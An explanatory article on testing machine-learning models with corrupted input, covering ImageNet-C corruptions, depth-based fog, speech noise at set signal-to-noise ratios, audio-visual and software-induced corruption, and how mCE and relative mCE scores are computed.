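# Testing deployed models on noisy and corrupted input: how it is done and what the results show

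## What corrupted input is and how it differs from other test conditions

Corrupted input is input that has lost quality before it reaches a machine-learning model, such as a blurred photograph, a voice recording full of hiss or a request full of typing errors. Developers usually measure a model's performance on clean examples. Corruption tests repeat the measurement on degraded examples to find out how much of that performance the model keeps in real use. Most of the research concerns images.

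A camera trap is a heat- or motion-triggered camera that biologists leave in one place to monitor animals. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied traps that took one to five frames per trigger, about a second apart, and that a biologist visited once a month to change the batteries and memory card. Nobody is there to retake a bad picture, and bad pictures are common. Stančić, Vyroubal and Slijepčević (2022), in *Classification Efficiency of Pre-Trained Deep CNN Models on Camera Trap Images*, used 293,604 images from Croatia, of which 1,630 showed a lynx. About 600 of the lynx images were so poor that even a person found them hard to classify. Some were nearly black, and in others the animal had moved too fast or come too close.

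Suppose a classifier sorts the pictures from one such camera. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a picture, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as coyote, bobcat or deer. If the correct label is y, the model's clean accuracy is the share of clear pictures for which f(x) = y. Some pictures, however, are taken in fog or at night, when the lack of light makes the sensor's pictures grainy. Fog, darkness and grain are corruptions because they degrade the picture without changing its correct label, and nobody designed them to fool this particular model. Grain is also noise, which means a random corruption.

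These are physical corruptions, because they were present when the camera took the picture. Testers more often use synthetic corruptions, which software applies afterwards to a clean picture x. The software is a corruption function c, and the model receives c(x) instead of x. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) gives an example with bird classifiers. To imitate a noisy sensor, the researchers added a random number from a bell curve to each pixel value and widened the curve in steps, from a standard deviation of 0 to 0.40. To imitate darkness, they dimmed the pictures from full brightness to 30%. The strength of a corruption is called its severity, and many tests number it from 1 to 5.

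### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take a set C of corruption functions and give each a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. Corruption robustness is then

E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where P is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly drawn labelled picture right after corruption c, and E_c is the average of that probability over the corruptions in C.

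Corruption robustness depends on how the corruptions are weighted. Suppose the hillside classifier gets 60% of foggy pictures right, 50% of dark ones and 40% of grainy ones. If the three conditions are equally common, its corruption robustness is 50%. If 80% of the corrupted pictures are foggy, 10% are dark and 10% are grainy, the same model's robustness is 57%. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which corruptions it includes and in what proportions.

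The formula also draws the corruption independently of the picture, but in real camera images the corruption can depend on the subject. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023), some species are active only at night, so the only pictures of them are often dark, blurred and noisy. A classifier trained on such pictures can learn to treat blur as a sign of a nocturnal animal, such as a bat. Blurring every species equally would remove that clue, so the test would not measure accuracy at the site.

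Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

min_δ P( f(x + δ) = y ), with ‖δ‖ < b

where δ is a change added to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size and b is a small budget. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that somebody has chosen because it makes this classifier fail. Read literally, the formula picks one δ for all pictures. Attackers usually compute a fresh one for each picture, which can only lower the result.

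Corruption tests measure average rather than minimum performance, and they also differ from adversarial tests in the size of the changes and how they are chosen. Fog may change nearly every pixel by far more than an adversarial test's small limit allows, and its effect on the image does not depend on how the classifier works. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to fool the classifier and may be too faint for a person to notice. A classifier that withstands one kind of change may still fail on the other, but the two kinds of robustness are related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made classifiers noticeably more stable under ordinary small changes.

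### Other ways in which test data can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Corruption is a kind of covariate shift, which is itself a kind of distribution shift. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same.

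Much covariate shift involves no damage to the input. When Beery and colleagues tested an animal classifier on new pictures from the sites that had supplied its training data, it got 19% of them wrong. At new sites in the same region, with the same species, the error was 41%. The bushes and rocks behind the animals had changed, along with the general lighting. A report of "poor robustness to distribution shift" may refer to this kind of failure and not cover corrupted images, such as those with fog.

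Label noise refers to errors in the labels a model learns from. If a volunteer files a hundred bobcat photos under "coyote", the photos are intact but the model is taught the wrong answer. A model can handle corrupted images well and still handle label noise badly. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3, a family of image models from Meta, had the lowest error of the models it compared on a standard set of corrupted photographs. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) trained a smaller member of the family to read chest X-rays and introduced errors into up to 40% of the labels. With correct labels, it ranked first of three starting points, scoring 90.3 on a scale where 100 means that the model always ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. At 40% label noise it ranked last, behind an older starting point that scored 80.7. The two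 experiments used different model sizes and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they are reason enough to treat robustness to corrupted input and robustness to label noise as separate properties.

An image of an unknown class differs from a corrupted image because the list of labels contains no right answer for it. *Weakly Supervised Faster-RCNN+FPN to classify animals in camera trap images* (2022) shows a palm cockatoo, a bird that earlier field campaigns had never photographed. The classifier labelled it as one of its known species, and a sharper picture would not have helped. The system needs a way to answer "none of these", so tests for unknown classes score whether a model declines to choose a label, while corruption tests score whether it names the animal correctly.

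Sometimes the correct label for an image changes while the image stays the same. *Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) describes a porcupine from the Colombian Caribbean that zoologists recognised as a separate species, *Coendou vossi*, in 2025. ChatGPT identified a photograph of it by the superseded name, which would have been acceptable a few years earlier. Here p(y|x) has changed, which the definition of covariate shift excludes.

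On a working camera, all of this happens together. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each and found that both the backgrounds and the mix of species shifted markedly from one period to the next. If accuracy at a site falls between October and January, the cause may be fog, snow on the ground, or the departure of the one species the model recognised well. Synthetic corruption lets the tester compare results on the same picture with and without fog, and so attribute any difference to the fog alone.

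### Fog too thick to see through, and a typo that changes the request

A valid corruption must leave the correct answer unchanged, and software cannot check whether it does. For example, if a tester adds so much fog to a photo of an animal that nobody could name the animal, the photo may no longer be a fair test.

Biologists can label a frame "coyote" even when fog hides the animal. Beery and colleagues explain that when a frame is unreadable, the biologist looks at an easier frame from the same sequence and uses its label for both. They therefore scored their classifier in two ways. Its error at new sites was 41% when they scored each frame separately, and 35% when they took only the most confident answer from each sequence. But a classifier that receives only the unreadable frame can do no better than guess the most common animal, so its error on such frames reflects the fog rather than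 its ability to recognize animals.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. They showed about 2,000 participants pictures of cars altered in eight ways. To compare different kinds of alteration, they used a scale of visual change that runs from 0 (no visible loss) towards 1 and is calculated as one minus a standard score of image quality. For artificial frost, they concluded that a model's accuracy should not drop as long as the visual change stays at or below 0.84, which is heavy frost. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the idea to 14 corruptions and to the full range from an unaltered picture to one with no visible information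 left. They found a wider gap between people and models than earlier tests had suggested.

The human range has limits as a standard for judging models. The 0.84 figure applies only to frost and cars. Fog was not among the eight alterations tested, and a coyote is harder to make out than a car. People can also miss things that are in a picture. In one camera-trap image, a running rat fills 0.17% of the frame and becomes visible only after magnification and added contrast. An error within the human range is therefore the model's fault, but an error outside it may be no one's. It is better to report pictures outside the range separately than to leave them out, because the biologist still has to work with whatever labels the system gives them.

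The same difficulty is sharper with text, because a typo can turn one valid request into another. If a user who means to write "wake me at 8" types "wkae me at 8", the input is corrupted and the right response is an alarm at eight. If they type "wake me at 9", the sentence has no visible error, and an assistant that sets the alarm for nine has responded correctly to the text. A program that changes characters at random will produce both kinds of error, and unless someone checks its output, the test will count the second as a model failure, even though the input doesn't contain the intended time. If the message had continued "because my train leaves at 8.40", the model could have used the conflict between the times to detect a possible mistake, and the best response would have been to ask the user about it.

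### Streams, and models that change while they run

A camera trap's pictures arrive as a stream, a sequence in which the system must answer for each input before it sees the next. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) describes the online setting this way and specifies that the system receives no labels. If fog lifts at the tenth picture, the system cannot use that clearer picture to answer for the ninth.

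Experiments often relax the rule for online testing a little. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023) released pictures in batches of 64, so a model could process 64 foggy scenes together before making predictions. Schneider and colleagues included a legitimate but non-online condition, in which the model could process all 50,000 pictures with a given corruption first.

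A frozen model goes through the stream unchanged. The word covers its parameters, the numbers that training has set, and also any internal statistics. Many image classifiers contain layers that rescale signals inside the network with a mean and a variance recorded during training. Somebody who recomputes that mean and variance on foggy pictures has altered the model, even if every trained weight stays put. An adapting model does change during use, and where it has only the unlabelled inputs to learn from, researchers speak of test-time adaptation. Alfarra and colleagues write the general step as

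θ(t+1) = α θ(t) + (1 − α) θ̂(t)

where θ(t) stands for the parameters when picture t arrives, θ̂(t) for the parameters after the method has adjusted them to that picture, and α for the share of the old values that survives. With α = 1 the parameters never move.

If a model adapts during testing, its prediction for the five-hundredth image depends on the 499 before it, so its accuracy can change with the order of the images. A frozen model's accuracy does not depend on the order, because the model makes the same prediction for an image wherever it appears in the stream.

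Updating a model can make it worse, even when it has labels to learn from. The streams used by Jeon and colleagues are easier than the online setting because the model can train on labelled pictures from all earlier periods before it is tested on the next one. Across 20 of their cameras, a wildlife model left unchanged averaged 75.8%. Plain retraining on everything seen so far lowered the average to 53.2%, while a more careful training method raised it to 82.2%.

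### The ResNet-50 baseline

The most common introductory example is ResNet-50, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Its accuracy is 76.1% on uncorrupted photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Sreeram and colleagues report an accuracy of 18% on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to ImageNet photographs.

That number applies only to the highest severity, level 5, and combines very different results. Alfarra and colleagues found that the frozen model was right on 58.9% of pictures with altered brightness, 24.4% of foggy ones and 2.2% of those with Gaussian noise. Schneider and colleagues measured an average of 39.2% across all five levels. Some of the loss at level 5 may also be unavoidable for any model. *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark for image models, leaves that level out because the damage often hides the object.

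ResNet-50 is an older model that many papers use as a baseline. Current models do much better, though they still have the same weakness. *DINOv3* reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for its largest model, against 24.1 for its predecessor. These scores are calculated differently from the plain accuracies above, so the 19.6 can't be compared with the 18%. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They judged the models generally non-robust and found that the edits also lowered accuracy in applications built on them.

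## The corruptions used in tests and how they are made

ResNet-50's 18% score on ImageNet-C depends on how software altered the photographs before the model received them. Each corruption in such a test is a short calculation that imitates a real cause but always leaves part of it out.

### Photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They applied 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) at five severities each, which gives 75 corrupted copies of every photograph and 3.75 million pictures in total. Where possible, they also varied the corruption within a severity, so the fog differs from one picture to the next. The table lists the real-world causes they give for the corruptions. The settings come from YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of their code. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

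| Corruption | Real cause | What the software does | Setting, severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random number to each colour value | Standard deviation 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Shot noise | Light arrives in separate particles | Replaces each value with a random particle count | 60 to 3 particles at full brightness |
| Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets some values to 0 or 1 | 3% to 27% of values |
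| Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Averages each pixel with a disc of neighbours | Radius 3 to 10 pixels |
| Frosted glass blur | Frosted windows | Swaps nearby pixels, with a blur before and after | Shifts of up to 1 to 4 pixels |
| Motion blur | Fast camera movement | Smears the picture in one random direction | Spread 3 to 15 pixels |
| Zoom blur | Camera rushing towards the object | Averages the picture with enlarged copies | Up to about 10% to 30% larger |
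| Snow | Snowfall | Adds streaked flakes and whitens the picture | Weight of original picture 0.8 to 0.55 |
| Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Blends in a photograph of ice | Weight of ice 0.4 to 0.75 |
| Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern and reduces contrast | About 40% to 25% of contrast left |
| Brightness | Changing daylight | Raises the brightness | By 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | Pulls values towards the picture's average | 40% to 5% of the difference left |
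| Elastic transformation | None given | Stretches or squeezes small regions | Several linked settings |
| Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution picture | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again | 60% to 25% of the width |
| JPEG compression | Saving as a small file | Compresses the picture | Quality setting 25 to 7 |

Gaussian noise is the easiest to follow on a single pixel. A colour pixel holds one value each for red, green and blue. Suppose the red value x is 0.60, which an ordinary image file stores as 153 on a scale from 0 to 255. The software draws a random number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

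x′ = clip(x + c·z)

where c is the standard deviation for the chosen severity, and "clip" turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If z happens to be 1.5, the red value changes as follows.

| Severity | c | x + c·z | After clipping | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 183 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 198 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 221 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 252 |
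| 5 | 0.38 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 255 |

The green and blue channels get separate random draws, so the noise is coloured. At severity 5, about a fifth of the values that start at 0.60 end up at exactly 0 or 1, and the image no longer contains any information about their original values.

Shot noise depends on how bright the pixel is. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a neural network on all three noise types, replaces a pixel value x with x′ = clip(k/c), where k is a random count of light particles that averages c·x. At severity 5, c is 3, so a pixel value of 0.60 gives an average count of 1.8. The new value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and it is 0 about one time in six. *ConwayNet* also adds four settings harsher than the usual five. Its strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1.20, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

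Some of the table's calculations only partly imitate the causes listed for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light, but their noisy pictures are not dark. Their brightness corruption only brightens, and their contrast corruption only lowers contrast. So none of the 15 types imitates nightfall, when a camera trap's pictures become both dark and grainy. The frost corruption also has little variety, because the code in YAMLE lists six photographs of ice but chooses only among the first five. Every frosted picture therefore shows a piece of one of those five.

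The same severity number can mean different things for different corruptions and picture sizes. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, from severity 3, while shot noise did so from severity 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions of their test for small pictures. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the code sets severity 5 Gaussian noise at 0.10, which is weaker than severity 2 for full-size photographs.

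*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) describes a way to put different corruptions on one scale. The researchers added Gaussian noise to clean pictures at 40 strengths and scored each result with an automatic measure of visible change. For each ImageNet-C corruption, they then looked for the noise strength with the closest score. Their measurements also matched the five standard deviations in the table. The conversion's accuracy depends on the measure of visible change, and equally visible corruptions may not be equally difficult for a classifier.

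Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. A tester who reruns the code without this step gets slightly different pictures, with different random draws. For this reason, the dataset's creators say in its instructions that they strongly prefer tests on the released files. Code can also differ between libraries. YAMLE's developers, for example, rewrote the motion blur to avoid depending on another library, so two papers can both report accuracy under "motion blur, severity 3" but have used different blurs.

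There are also four extra types, one for each group: speckle noise, which grows with the brightness of the pixel; Gaussian blur, which gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens; and saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker. Developers are meant to tune a method on these four and keep the main 15 for the final test. A developer who tunes on the main 15 will overestimate how well the model handles new types.

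### Adding the depth of the scene

Real fog hides a distant hill before it hides a nearby coyote. ImageNet-C's fog takes no account of distance, and its defocus blur affects everything in the picture equally. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, created 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. For fog they used a standard formula from optics:

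I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here x is a position in the picture, R is the clean value there, A is the brightness of the fog and d is the distance. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is t, and β sets how thick the fog is. Suppose a coyote stands 10 metres away and a dark rock lies 60 metres away, both with a clean value of 0.20. With β = 0.05 per metre and A = 0.90, 61% of the coyote's light gets through and its value rises to 0.48. Only 5% of the rock's light gets through, so its value rises to 0.87, almost the same as the fog.

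To blur a photograph by distance, the software divides the scene into layers, keeps one sharp, and blurs the others according to their distance from it. To add motion blur, the software turns the photograph into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it, and combines the views, which smears near objects more than far ones. The moving camera also exposes surfaces that the photograph didn't show, so the software has to generate them.

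Other corruptions in the set add shadows or a flash, hide an object behind furniture, or pass the scene through video compression. Kar and colleagues also included a low-light corruption, which ImageNet-C lacks, that darkens the picture and then adds noise. To keep severities comparable, they adjusted each corruption that has an ImageNet-C counterpart until the two had the same average score on a standard measure of image similarity at each severity level.

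Ordinary photographs don't record how far away objects are, so Kar and colleagues estimated the distances with MiDaS, a model that predicts depth from a single picture. They checked the estimates on 1,280 corrupted pictures of scanned scenes whose true depth they knew. A vision model's errors on pictures corrupted using estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors on pictures corrupted using true depth. Corruptions involving shadows or hidden objects need a full three-dimensional model of the scene, so they can't be made for most photographs.

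To check how realistic their focus effects were, Kar and colleagues compared them on 200 pictures with the same effects made in Adobe After Effects, a professional visual effects program. They gave both versions to a model that predicts which way each surface faces, and its errors on the two correlated at 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur agreed with After Effects less well. Because the comparison covered only focus and both versions were made in software, it offers no direct evidence about real lenses or fog.

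When Kar and colleagues applied both sets of corruptions to ImageNet, the models ranked in broadly the same order, but adding depth changed some conclusions. A training method called ANT had beaten another, AugMix, on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on the depth-based corruptions. A developer choosing between them for an outdoor camera would therefore have had less reason to prefer ANT.

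### Speech and background noise

Engineers describe noise in a recording by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else. Power here is the average of the squared values of the sound wave. The ratio is in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power, as when a café is as loud at the microphone as the person speaking. Each additional 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so the speech has ten times the power of the noise at 10 dB and a thousand times at 30 dB. A lower ratio makes the test harder.

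To reach a chosen SNR, a tester multiplies the noise recording by a factor before adding it to the speech. Suppose the speech has a power of 0.04 and the café recording 0.01. For 10 dB, the noise must have a power of 0.004. Because power depends on the square of the amplitude, the factor is the square root of 0.004/0.01, or about 0.63. For 0 dB, the noise power must be 0.04, so the factor is 2.

Speech researchers were testing in this way long before ImageNet-C. The Aurora-2 test, from 2000, adds recorded noise to strings of spoken digits at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. It concentrates on background noise, and digits are easy for a modern system to recognize. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) is a much wider test, with 114 scenarios. It starts with clean English and Spanish speech, including audiobooks and TED talks, and adds street sounds, music, other voices and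 hiss. It also adds echoes and the acoustics of real and simulated rooms, and changes the speed, pitch and volume of the speech. For background noise, the software picks a recording at random for each utterance and cuts or repeats it to match the length of the utterance.

Shah and colleagues list their four levels of noise as 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB in their settings, but give a range of 10 to 40 dB in their main text. Relative to the speech, noise at 0 dB has ten times the power of noise at 10 dB, so a result for "the highest severity" could refer to recordings with quite different amounts of noise.

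Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words the transcript gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Shah and colleagues measured how much each scenario raised this rate, then adjusted the increase for how much the scenario degraded the sound, so that hard scenarios would not dominate the average. On English speech, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 had the lowest average adjusted increase, at 13.0. Nvidia's Canary came fifth with 17.5, although it led a popular public ranking of speech recognisers on which Whisper was tenth. Canary also did better on clean speech, with a word error rate of 6.0% against Whisper's 8.0%.

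The separate scenarios explain much of this reversal. Canary handled background noise almost as well as Whisper, with an adjusted increase in score of 4.4 against Whisper's 3.1. Special effects, such as changes of speed and pitch, raised Canary's score by 15.0 and Whisper's by 2.8. Echoes and room acoustics raised Canary's by 15.3 and Whisper's by 4.5. The two models would have looked nearly equal in a test that only added noise. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and the amount of training data had little effect.

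The largest increases for the leading English models came from real recordings of dinner parties and meetings. With distant microphones, Whisper's adjusted increase was 40.9. These recordings were compared with clean audiobook speech, so the figure includes the difference between reading aloud and chatting as well as the effect of the room. Adding noise to a recording doesn't reproduce the way people in a loud room raise their voices and repeat themselves. The recorded speaker still reads calmly, even when the noise is as loud as the voice (0 dB).

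### Several sensors at once

*AVRobustBench* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) has 15 corruptions that damage video and sound together, as a downpour would, each at five severities. The rain corruption covers the video with bluish drops and adds the sound of heavy rain. The smoke corruption adds a grey haze, sirens and alarms. The interference corruption rotates the video at random and cuts out the sound, as if someone were fiddling with the equipment. The environmental sounds come from Freesound, an online library of recordings, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) sets how loud they are.

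For their main result, Maharana and colleagues corrupted both the picture and the sound in short clips from two collections. They tested CAV-MAE, a model that combines picture and sound, on these clips and averaged its accuracy over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

| Collection | Clean accuracy | Loss, video only | Loss, sound only | The two losses added | Loss, both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
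| VGGSound | 65.5% | 9.5 points | 15.0 points | 24.5 points | 30.0 points |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 88.1% | 12.6 points | 7.1 points | 19.7 points | 30.0 points |

In both collections, corrupting picture and sound together reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from corrupting each alone, probably because the model relies on the intact input when only one is corrupted. Testing a system's camera and microphone separately will therefore underestimate the loss in a storm that affects both.

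Some of the pairings are less natural than others. Rain has a characteristic sound, but frost on a lens is silent, and Maharana and colleagues gave it a rough, gritty sound. The test always pairs smoke with sirens, though a real fire may burn for some time before anyone calls for help. The losses above apply to these particular combinations.

Cars often combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Driving benchmarks include bad weather, and some also imitate broken equipment. The software imitates a lost frame by withholding one camera's picture or repeating the previous one, and it imitates missing beams by deleting rows of laser points. If a 32-beam lidar loses every second beam, a distant pedestrian may fall between the remaining 16.

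Misalignment breaks the match between two sensors' data but leaves the data from each intact. If a knock turns a camera by one degree relative to the lidar, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from where the lidar places it. A delay can have the same effect. If a camera picture arrives a tenth of a second late, a car crossing at 15 metres per second has already moved 1.5 metres from where the picture shows it. Both sensors would pass if tested separately, but the system that combines them could still get the car's position wrong.

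### When the software changes the picture

Moving a model to another computer can change the pixel values it receives for the same photograph. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such differences on more than 20 models. Suppose engineers train the hillside classifier on one company's processors and install it on a small device from another. The device must first decode each JPEG file, turning the compressed data back into pixels. Some decoders use a faster, approximate calculation, so their pixel values differ slightly. The device then resizes the picture, and the new pixel values depend on which of several formulas it uses.

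ResNet-50's accuracy in this experiment started at 76.39%. Changing the decoder lowered it by 0.98 percentage points on average, and changing the resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. These losses are small compared with those on ImageNet-C, but a person would be unlikely to notice any change in the picture.

The device may also store the model's numbers less precisely. This changes the calculation rather than the input, so it is not strictly a corruption, but the effect on a user is the same. Changing ResNet-50 from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points by itself, but accounted for 1.09 points of the loss when combined with the other changes. All the changes together lowered accuracy by 3.95 points, which left ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 was under its original settings.

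The largest combined loss in classification was 9.97 points, for a tiny model designed for cheap chips. A system that finds and outlines objects lost 10.67 points on the usual detection score, from a starting score of only 37.36. The language models were tested only with reduced precision, and each lost less than half a percentage point. These are older models, and the study did not cover the recent practice of storing numbers in even fewer bits.

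In a separate experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with one resizing method had an accuracy of 76.6% when tested with that method and 72.1% when tested with another. Switching resizing methods at random during training removed much of this gap, and accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across six methods. Well-known methods for making models robust to corrupted images were less reliable. Some made the model less sensitive to a change of decoder but more sensitive to resizing.

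These results also suggest that if two laboratories load the ImageNet-C files with different decoders and resizing methods, their results for the same model could differ by a point or more for that reason alone.

### Faults that tests rarely simulate

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the JPEG compression of every file. Combining corruptions quickly increases the number of tests. Fifteen types form 210 ordered pairs, and with five severities for each member of a pair, there are 5,250 combinations to test, compared with 75 for single corruptions.

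When a test combines corruptions, their order matters because one can weaken another. If the software adds Gaussian noise at severity 5 and then defocus blur at severity 1, the blur replaces each pixel with the average of about 29 pixels. Averaging 29 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √29, or about 5.4, so it falls from 0.38 to about 0.07, which is weaker than severity 1 noise. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the blur doesn't reduce the noise, and a test that adds the noise first is much too easy.

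Most tests also use each picture separately. ImageNet-P, a companion set by Hendrycks and Dietterich, partly addresses faults that develop over time. It contains short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame, covering ten kinds of change with more than 30 frames in each sequence. These sequences are long enough to reveal a model that switches between two answers, but too short to represent lasting faults such as mud on a camera trap's lens, which can stay there until the biologist's next monthly visit.

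A persistent fault makes errors repeat. Suppose a wildlife camera has mud on its lens, takes three frames of each animal, and feeds them to a classifier that misreads 40% of muddy frames. If the errors were independent, all three answers would be wrong only 6.4% of the time, and a biologist could often rely on one of the other frames when one was misread. If the mud hides the same part of the animal in every frame, all three could be wrong nearly 40% of the time. A loose cable instead makes good pictures alternate with blank ones, and average accuracy on separate pictures would not distinguish this from a steady mild fault.

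Kar and colleagues dealt with distance, but faults also depend on other features of the scene. ImageNet-C adds snow to every photograph, including those taken indoors, and the flakes never settle on the ground or on an animal's back. In dim light, many cameras keep the shutter open longer to compensate, so a running animal and the rock beside it both come out dark and grainy, but only the animal is smeared.

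## How robustness scores are computed

Testing a model on all of ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Most papers condense these into one or two numbers, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the formula used.

### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored every model against AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a model gets wrong after corruption c at severity s. The model's corruption error for c is

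CE(c) = Σ E_model(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Papers usually give both as percentages.

ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise. This means that it makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 80% of the pictures wrong. AlexNet gets 88.6% of the noisy pictures wrong, averaged over the severity levels, so ResNet-50's error rate is 0.80 × 88.6%, or about 71%. For fog, ResNet-50's corruption error is 66 and AlexNet's error rate is 81.9%, which gives ResNet-50 an error rate of about 54%.

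ResNet-50's mCE, averaged over all 15 corruptions, is 76.7. Converting each corruption error back in the same way gives an average error rate of about 61%, which agrees with the 39.2% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues measured. A model can score above 100. SqueezeNet, a network built to be small, has an mCE of 104.4 because it makes more errors than AlexNet.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more influence than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. Lowering a model's error rate by one percentage point therefore reduces its corruption error by 1.1 points for impulse noise and 1.8 points for brightness. As a result, two models that get the same total number of pictures wrong can have different mCEs.

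Any other model could replace AlexNet as the reference. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test for recognising handwritten Tamil characters, also reports an mCE, but it uses different pictures and ten corruptions of its own, so its values can't be compared with those from ImageNet-C.

### Relative mCE and the 2019 results

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any picture, clean or corrupted. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each corruption adds to the clean error:

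Relative CE(c) = Σ [E_model(s, c) − E_model(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Gaussian noise adds about 47 points to ResNet-50's clean error of 23.9% and 45.1 points to AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%. The ratio of these increases is 104%, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy to this noise than AlexNet does. The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

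| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer errors in general.

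ResNet-50's score of 105 depends heavily on two corruptions that affect AlexNet little. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to AlexNet's error and elastic transformation only 21.1, so a modestly larger increase for ResNet-50 produces a large ratio. ResNet-50's relative scores for the two are 132 and 146, while its average over the other 13 is 99.8, almost the same as AlexNet's. This supports the finding of little progress, but not a claim that ResNet-50 is more fragile than AlexNet.

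Some networks in the same experiments did improve. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but has a lower mCE and relative mCE, so its advantage on corrupted pictures can't come from higher clean accuracy.

The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose that the reference model gets 40% of clean pictures and 80% of corrupted ones wrong, and compare two invented classifiers:

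| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 50% | 50/80 = 62.5 | 40/40 = 100 |
| Classifier B | 40% | 56% | 56/80 = 70 | 16/40 = 40 |

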